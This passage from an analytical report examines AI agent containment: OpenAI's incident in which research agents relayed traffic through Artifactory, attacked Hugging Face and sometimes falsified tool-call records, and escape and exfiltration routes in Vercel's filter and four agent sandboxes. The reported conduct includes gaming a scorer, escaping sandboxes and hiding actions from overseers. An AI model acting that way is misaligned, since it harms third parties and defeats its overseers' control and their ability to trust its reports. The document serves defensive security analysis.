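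Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's own runs, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An agent stuck on a software problem may look for another version of the software, and this led agents to Artifactory. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the board.

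OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers online. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks within hours of setting up the board. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that check worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

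The second explanation is more convincing, since agents that already have the answers have little reason to steal them. It still warrants some caution, because OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed its questions with the investigators and could redact non-public information from the result. The text was also so long that the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, and they caught it making mistakes.

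Either way, the agents knew the attack was outside their task. It would have been very hard to predict that they would use a package service as a base for hacking a company to learn about an imaginary check. OpenAI could more easily have asked what an agent could reach by misusing Artifactory in every possible way.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made three changes that bear directly on the channels:

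- Code that is untrusted or high-risk must run in a virtual machine. During the shutdown OpenAI required a microVM for all work in the research container system.
- Two separate controls limit this code's network access, one at the sandbox and the other in the surrounding cluster.
- OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research container system.

The virtual machines should make escapes like the one on July 9 harder. But they wouldn't have kept the agents off the internet, because an agent in a microVM could have sent Artifactory the same requests. The block on direct traffic had worked, so a second network control adds little if it only repeats that block. Its value depends on the new rule that high-risk work must also have no indirect route to the internet, and on whether OpenAI finds all of those routes.

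Removing Artifactory closed the known path out, but some agents still need outside material. OpenAI lets high-risk work use a service that provides cached internet content for particular purposes. Other research can use the same service to fetch live pages with case-by-case approval, so the service evidently still has internet access, much as Artifactory did. It may be far narrower and better guarded, but a fault in it could open the same kind of path.

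Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. OpenAI's later experiments give this some support. When the company ran the agents with the software and standing instructions that its customers get, their tendency to compromise the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold. This measure takes little effort, but with tens of thousands of agents, even the reduced tendency may be too high.

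OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents stated their plans openly in their reasoning, but it is easier to build an alarm for an incident after reading the transcripts. The June alert had worked too, so the more important change may be a new rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

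### Vercel's filter

Vercel Sandbox runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs. Writing for Vercel in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) explains that a microVM doesn't stop code from sending out whatever it can read. Tuttle lists several ways around a network boundary, including using a trusted package service as a relay. The post appeared on August 11, two weeks after OpenAI named Artifactory, so Tuttle probably had that case in mind.

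Vercel filters outbound traffic on the host, where guest root can't change the filter. An encrypted connection normally begins by sending the name of the destination site unencrypted. The filter checks that name against the customer's list, and checks the IP address against any ranges the customer has allowed or blocked. If the connection passes, the filter forwards it without decrypting it.

Vercel acknowledges in its documentation that an encrypted request can be meant for a different site from the one named at the start of the connection, and that some servers will accept it. The filter doesn't detect this mismatch. For domains the customer selects, Vercel can decrypt the traffic and apply rules to the request itself.

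Vercel was confident enough to offer up to $1 million in rewards for defeating the filter or escaping from the virtual machine, in a two-week programme described in ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*. The programme was due to close by September 1. Its terms (Vercel, 2026) excluded container escapes that got no further than the guest's operating system, because Vercel doesn't regard the container as a security boundary. Anthropic took the same view of the protections inside Cowork's guest.

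On October 12 the startup AIR published a way to bypass the filter. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the method depends on how servers handle digital certificates, the files that computers use to prove their identity. Hostile code in the guest could make an approved server contact an unapproved one and pass data to it. The guest never connected to the unapproved server, so the filter had nothing to block. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the method, but couldn't rule it out.

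Vercel's response is known only through AIR, whose co-founder, Niv Hoffman, said Vercel needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the problem. Vercel didn't immediately reply to Smalley. The difficulty is plausible because the misbehaving server may belong to another company and Vercel's filter compares names as designed. Hoffman also said the flaw seemed to have existed for a long time. If so, it was probably there during the reward programme.

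Hoffman compared the finding to a small version of the Hugging Face incident. The comparison is fair with respect to the path, but AIR demonstrated a data leak, while OpenAI's agents could also get replies from the internet. They needed those replies to search for credentials and control other computers.

### Relaying a request and judging a destination

Artifactory made requests on the agents' behalf. A relay like this can inspect each request in full, refuse any that isn't for a known package and record who made it. But it needs its own internet access and a lot of code to interpret what guests and outside sites send it. If that code fails, a guest may gain access to everything the relay can reach.

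Vercel's filter does much less. For ordinary traffic, it reads a name and an address, decides whether to allow the connection, and forwards it if approved. It doesn't need to store files that other guests can see. This leaves less room for bugs, but the filter still runs on the host, so a serious bug could be dangerous, as the networking code in Trail of Bits' QEMU machines was. The filter also can't tell a download from an upload. Once it approves a connection, the customer depends on how somebody else's server behaves. Files left Cowork in the same way, through Anthropic's own approved address.

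The two methods are similar. OpenAI's block on direct traffic was in effect a destination filter with a very short list of approved destinations, including Artifactory. In both cases the filter worked, but an approved destination forwarded traffic to an unapproved one. A shorter list helps only if the operator also knows what each approved destination can connect to.

Tuttle suggests installing packages during a trusted set-up stage, then removing access to the package site before the agent's code runs. This would close both kinds of path for packages, though the agent may still need a connection to its model or another service. An operator who can't predict every package could load a large collection in advance onto a server with no internet access and give guests read-only access to it. Guests then couldn't use the server to reach the internet or to leave a note.

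Some agents will still find that a package or file is missing. At OpenAI, the trouble in May began when agents couldn't reach files they needed for their tasks. An operator who removes a channel should therefore check that the agent can finish its work without it, or give the agent an acceptable way to report that it can't.

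## Four agent sandboxes of 2026 and the access they leave open

A coding agent's sandbox has to leave some channels open for the agent to do its work. Four systems from 2026 leave different channels open, and all four are designed on the assumption that a hostile agent may gain full control of its guest.

Docker Sandboxes is a free, closed-source product that came out on January 30, according to *SideKernel*. SideKernel itself is a Mac sandbox that Dimitrios Prasakis built at Georgia Tech and uses every day. Tracekit Box, from Cygnux Labs, is open-source and runs agents in Firecracker on Linux. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a research prototype from Imperial College London and Microsoft.

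| | What crosses the boundary | What enforces the rules | Where real credentials stay | What the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | Project files (optional), permitted connections, requests for SSH signatures, clipboard text | Programs on the host | The host | The host, and Docker's virtual machine monitor, file server and proxy |
| SideKernel | The current folder, connections, open ports, the clipboard | A program on the host, with the user's approval for some requests | The Mac's keychain | The Mac, Apple's Virtualization framework and SideKernel's own program |
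| Tracekit Box | Commands, permitted connections, a list of changes to the project | A host program and a separate "signer" | The host | The host, KVM, Firecracker and those two programs |
| Airlock | File and network requests | A second virtual machine | The second virtual machine | The processor, its firmware and the second virtual machine |

### One task and three ways to share the project

Suppose a developer wants an agent to replace an outdated library in a Git repository on the developer's computer and get the tests passing again. The project folder also contains the password for a test database, in a file that Git is set to ignore. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes three ways to give the agent the project.

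With a direct mount, which is the default if the developer starts the agent from the project folder, the agent can write to the real folder on the host. The developer sees each edit at once and can run the tests on the host while the agent is still working. According to Docker's *Architecture*, the folder has the same path in the guest by default, so the developer can open the paths shown in error messages.

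A hostile guest could read the database password and change or delete anything in the folder, including settings that host programs may run later. It might also reach a file outside the folder. If a project file is a hard link, a second name for a file elsewhere on the disk, any change the agent makes appears under both names. Docker's file rules don't prevent this because they check only the name the agent used.

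In clone mode, the guest can read the repository but not write to it, and the agent works on a private Git copy inside the guest. When the agent finishes, the developer fetches its commits and decides whether to merge them. A hostile guest could ruin only its own copy. The developer can keep working while the agent works, or give the project to several agents at once, without anyone overwriting anyone else's files.

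But the developer no longer sees the edits live, and the agent's copy presumably lacks any uncommitted changes. The agent can still read the database password, because the read-only share covers the whole folder, including files that Git ignores.

The third arrangement, which Docker added in version 0.42.0, has no shared project folder. The developer has to copy the project in or let the agent download it from a site such as GitHub. A hostile guest then can't read the database password or change the developer's folder. But an agent that sends its work back through GitHub needs permission to write there, so it could damage the online repository instead. The tests may also fail without the database password, and supplying it would let a hostile guest read it. The developer also loses any work not retrieved before the sandbox is deleted.

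For this task, clone mode seems the best compromise, provided the developer first moves the password out of the folder, as Docker advises. It is somewhat less convenient, but it protects the original project even if the agent has root access in the guest.

In all three arrangements, the sandbox has its own Docker engine, so the agent doesn't need the host's control socket. Docker gives this as a main reason for choosing a virtual machine over a container. The exception is a local MCP server, which the user runs on the host and which uses the host's Docker engine if it starts a container.

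Docker also connects its sandboxes to each other through a shared folder of "skills", which are instructions and scripts for agents. If a sandbox can write to this folder, a hostile agent in it can change the instructions that agents in other sandboxes follow. Most of Docker's documentation describes the folder as read-only by default, but a diagram on one page shows it as writable.

### Keys the agent can use but not copy

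The agent needs a key to reach its language model, and perhaps another for GitHub. If it could read these keys, it could send them to someone else. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how a proxy on the host avoids this:

1. The agent sends a request with a placeholder where the key should be.
2. The request leaves the guest, and the proxy checks its destination against the network rules.
3. The proxy looks up the key for that service, normally in the operating system's password store.
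4. The proxy puts the real key in the request's header and sends the request on over an encrypted connection.
5. The reply returns to the agent through the proxy.

The other three systems use versions of the same method. This prevents a hostile agent from keeping a key after the sandbox is gone, but the agent can still use the key while the sandbox is running. If a GitHub key allows deleting a repository, the agent can delete it without seeing the key, so users still have to choose keys with few permissions.

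The same limitation applies to SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and sign their work. By default, Docker lets programs in the guest have the host sign data with these keys. A hostile program can't copy a private key this way, but it can log in as the developer wherever the network rules allow.

A service may also repeat the key in its reply, such as in an error message. For keys that users set up themselves, Docker's proxy masks any copies it finds in the reply, though Docker says this can't catch every form a key might take. On Linux computers without a password store, Docker keeps the keys in an ordinary file that only file permissions protect.

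### Twelve flaws in Docker Sandboxes

stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists 12 flaws published between June and November 2026. For one of them, the attacker needed an account on the host. The other 11 were in channels or in host programs that handled what came through them.

The most severe flaw, rated 9.4 out of 10, was in the virtio-fs server on Macs. The server mishandled links, so a hostile guest could read or change files outside the shared folder and possibly run code on the host. VMware in 2008 and Kata in 2026 had also failed to keep a guest inside its shared folder.

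A milder flaw came from the same mistake as SharedRoot. Docker enforced read-only access inside the guest but not in the file server, so a hostile guest could write to a folder that the user had attached as read-only. MITRE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) lists versions 0.35.0 to 0.38.0 as affected.

Copying files instead of sharing them didn't avoid the problem. Two of the flaws were in code for copying or unpacking files, and both could let a hostile sandbox overwrite files outside the intended folder. Docker fixed one of these flaws in its desktop program on August 10.

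Clone mode was also vulnerable until Docker fixed it in version 0.50.0. A guest that had previously had write access to the repository could have left Git settings there that ran a program on the host when the developer later fetched an agent's work. The credential proxy had two flaws, one of which could reveal real login tokens to the guest.

OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) explains that Docker's list of permitted sites didn't apply to name lookups, the requests that turn a site's name into an address. A guest could therefore send data out by hiding it in the names it looked up. Docker now applies its network rules to lookups too.

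This record fits the idea that isolation fails at the channels, but it is a poor test of it because stack.watch counts only flaws in Docker's own product. Docker wrote its own virtual machine monitor but presumably relies on each operating system's hypervisor, so a flaw in KVM would be listed under Linux. The twelve known flaws also don't show that Docker Sandboxes is worse than the other three systems, which are newer or less widely used and have had much less outside scrutiny.

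### SideKernel's two boundaries

*SideKernel* divides a sandbox's traffic into two kinds. Traffic with the host crosses the "south" boundary, where controls protect the host's programs and unshared files. Traffic with the internet and other computers crosses the "north" boundary. Controls there stop the agent from sending out the files it has, and they protect the agent and outsiders from each other.

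The division is useful because a control on one side may do nothing for the other. Blocking internet access doesn't stop an agent from damaging files in a writable folder. If the folder is read-only but the agent has internet access, it can still send the files to a stranger.

Prasakis decided which channels to offer after surveying 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) currently ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never done so. The 33 current and former users named these difficulties most often:

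| Difficulty | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Setting up tools, settings and logins from scratch | 8 |
| Getting ports and networking to work | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host, or doing so fast enough | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Installing the sandbox | 5 |

Nine of the 26 current users had no significant difficulties.

Prasakis warns that the survey was informal and treats its results as anecdotal. Many respondents came from a professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online forums. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects sandbox use to be lower in the real world. However, 7 of the 35 who said they had never used a sandbox considered the one built into their coding agent sufficient. Some of them were probably using it, so the survey may have undercounted people with at least basic isolation.

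The answers also only modestly support the idea that inconvenience keeps people from using sandboxes. Of the 35 people who had never used one, 21 had never considered it, and only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult.

SideKernel automatically shares the current folder with the guest through virtio-fs, with write access. When a program in the guest opens a network port, SideKernel makes it available on the Mac. Text can pass through the clipboard in both directions. If the agent requests a file from outside the folder, the user has to approve it on the Mac. Prasakis accepts that a hostile agent could destroy the shared folder or offer a malicious service through a forwarded port.

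The network setting gives the agent either ordinary internet access or access only to Anthropic's API. The library upgrade would require allowing a package site and blocking everything else, which a user can't do. Even API-only access needs its own checks, because files left Cowork through the API's address in January.

Compared with running Claude Code directly on a Mac, SideKernel removes the agent's access to the disk outside the project folder, but it doesn't reduce what the agent can do to the folder itself.

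Prasakis compared SideKernel with similar products using 23 yes-or-no tests, each checking for a built-in feature. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and three others passed 12. The tests measure features, not safety, and a sandbox passes some of them by opening a channel between host and guest. For example, two of SideKernel's passes in file sharing were for the clipboard. Prasakis developed SideKernel and was the only tester, did not measure how hard the features were to use, and has not had SideKernel's security formally reviewed.

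Coding agents turn out to have a use for a shared clipboard, because developers like to paste screenshots into Claude Code. Docker failed both clipboard tests but has apparently added the features since. It now lets a guest write text to the host's clipboard, and advises users who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before pasting. Reading images from the clipboard is optional.

### Tracekit Box's three ports

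A Tracekit Box guest has no network card and no shared folder. It communicates with the host only through vsock, on three ports that *Tracekit Box* describes:

- The host uses one to send commands to a helper program in the guest and collect the agent's changes.
- Programs in the guest use another to send web requests to a proxy on the host.
- The guest uses the last to get its settings at start-up, after which the host closes it.

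One port carries everything the agent sends to the internet, so the proxy behind it has to choose which connections to allow. When a program requests a site on the user's list, the proxy looks up the address on the host and refuses the connection if the address belongs to the host or an internal network. It then checks with the signer, a separate program that applies a policy and signs a record of each decision. For a site that isn't on the list, the signer decides first, and then a person has two minutes to approve the connection.

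The guest can't look up names itself, which closes the route that Docker's June flaw left open. *Tracekit Box* cites a September report by OpenAI about a research agent that used this route to contact an outside chatbot.

For the library upgrade, Tracekit Box would copy the project onto a virtual disk, leaving out Git's own data and files whose names suggest credentials, so the agent would probably never receive the database password. The agent's changes would come back as a patch, a list of edits to each file. The host program checks that it and Git interpret the patch the same way, then asks the signer about every file before writing any of them.

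Changes to files that control automation, Git behaviour and some editor settings also need the user's explicit permission. Ordinary build files can run code too, but they are not on the list, presumably because agents often have good reasons to change them.

Tracekit Box replaces two broad channels with narrower services. Those services are custom code, however, and the whole system adds about 25,600 lines, roughly half as many as Firecracker has. The developers tested it with large amounts of malformed input and found and fixed nine flaws, six of them in the proxy. The worst could have sent a real key to the wrong site while the record showed the right one. Such testing is meant to find flaws, but the result also supports Anthropic's warning about custom components.

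All 13 checks of the complete system passed on a computer with KVM, in 28.5 seconds including the image download and start-up. The checks included attempts to reach a forbidden address and to misuse a key. Each check covers one example of a rule, and none involved a capable agent looking for a way out. There are no measurements of network speed or of the delay from the signer's decisions.

Tracekit Box doesn't yet run Firecracker's jailer, so an attacker who broke into Firecracker would face fewer restrictions than on a host that uses the jailer. All the published signed records come from a set-up in which another program running under the same user account on the host could have forged entries.

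Even a genuine record shows which sites the agent contacted but not necessarily what it sent them, so it doesn't prove that the agent did nothing harmful. *Tracekit Box* warns that a permitted site may pass data on to another site, which is how OpenAI's agents used Artifactory.

### Airlock's second virtual machine

Docker Sandboxes, SideKernel and Tracekit Box keep their checks on the host. An agent that takes over the host can turn the checks off or falsify the records. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their tool calls after leaving their containers. Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock to keep working even if the host is hostile.

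Airlock relies on confidential computing, a set of processor features that prevent the host's operating system and hypervisor from reading or changing a virtual machine's memory. The agent runs in one protected virtual machine. A second one, the Airlock VM, contains the rules, the keys and the logs. It also supplies the agent's devices, a job that normally belongs to the host:

1. At start-up, trusted firmware gives the two virtual machines a region of memory that only they can use, and stops the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host.
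2. When the agent opens a file or a connection, a driver in its machine puts a request in the shared region. The format is virtio, with small changes.
3. The firmware notifies the Airlock VM without involving the host.
4. The Airlock VM checks the request against the user's rules. If the rules allow it, the Airlock VM uses its own disk or network card to carry it out, and adds a real key where the agent supplied a fake one.
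5. The reply returns through the shared region.

The agent's machine has just two devices for outside data, one for files and one for sockets. OpenShell provides the network checks, and its supervisor runs in the Airlock VM.

This moves the trusted code more than it reduces it. The file device is based on virtio-fs and supplies the agent's whole file system, including the operating system, so a file server still has to interpret requests from a hostile guest. An agent that broke into that server would reach the Airlock VM instead of directly reaching the host, which is better for the host's owner. But the Airlock VM contains the keys and makes all the decisions, so Abdollahi and colleagues accept that enforcement ends if the agent takes it over. Even then, the agent could not alter log entries that the Airlock VM had already sent to an outside ledger.

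No processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale, so Abdollahi and colleagues measured Airlock on a cheap development board that imitates them in software:

| Measurement | Without Airlock | With Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for an agent task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds |
| Part of that time spent on local work | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds |
| Average task time with the outside ledger | not applicable | 95.0 seconds |

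These averages come from 12 tasks, each run six times with the agent program OpenClaw and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Local work took 33% longer, but total time rose by only 7% because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Airlock waits for the ledger to record each new encrypted connection before opening it, which added a quarter of a second per connection.

In separate tests, large transfers between the two machines ran at less than half the normal speed, while most file operations slowed by at most 14%. Writes that had to reach the disk immediately took 2.5 times as long as normal.

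The comparison probably understates the full overhead, because even the "without Airlock" runs used a protected virtual machine, so the figures leave out the overhead of moving the agent there from an ordinary one. Abdollahi and colleagues measured speed, but didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct or test whether an agent could break out.

Airlock leaves open some ways of communicating with a hostile host. The agent's machine contacts the host when it reads or changes certain device settings, and could encode a message in the values or the timing. Airlock also doesn't prevent misuse of a permitted website or stop the host from shutting everything down.

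Airlock is most useful to a company that runs many agents and worries about what happens after one of them takes over a server. A developer at a laptop would gain less. In the prototype, the agent's files are on a part of the disk that belongs to the Airlock VM, so a developer who wanted to edit the same project on the host would presumably need another channel.
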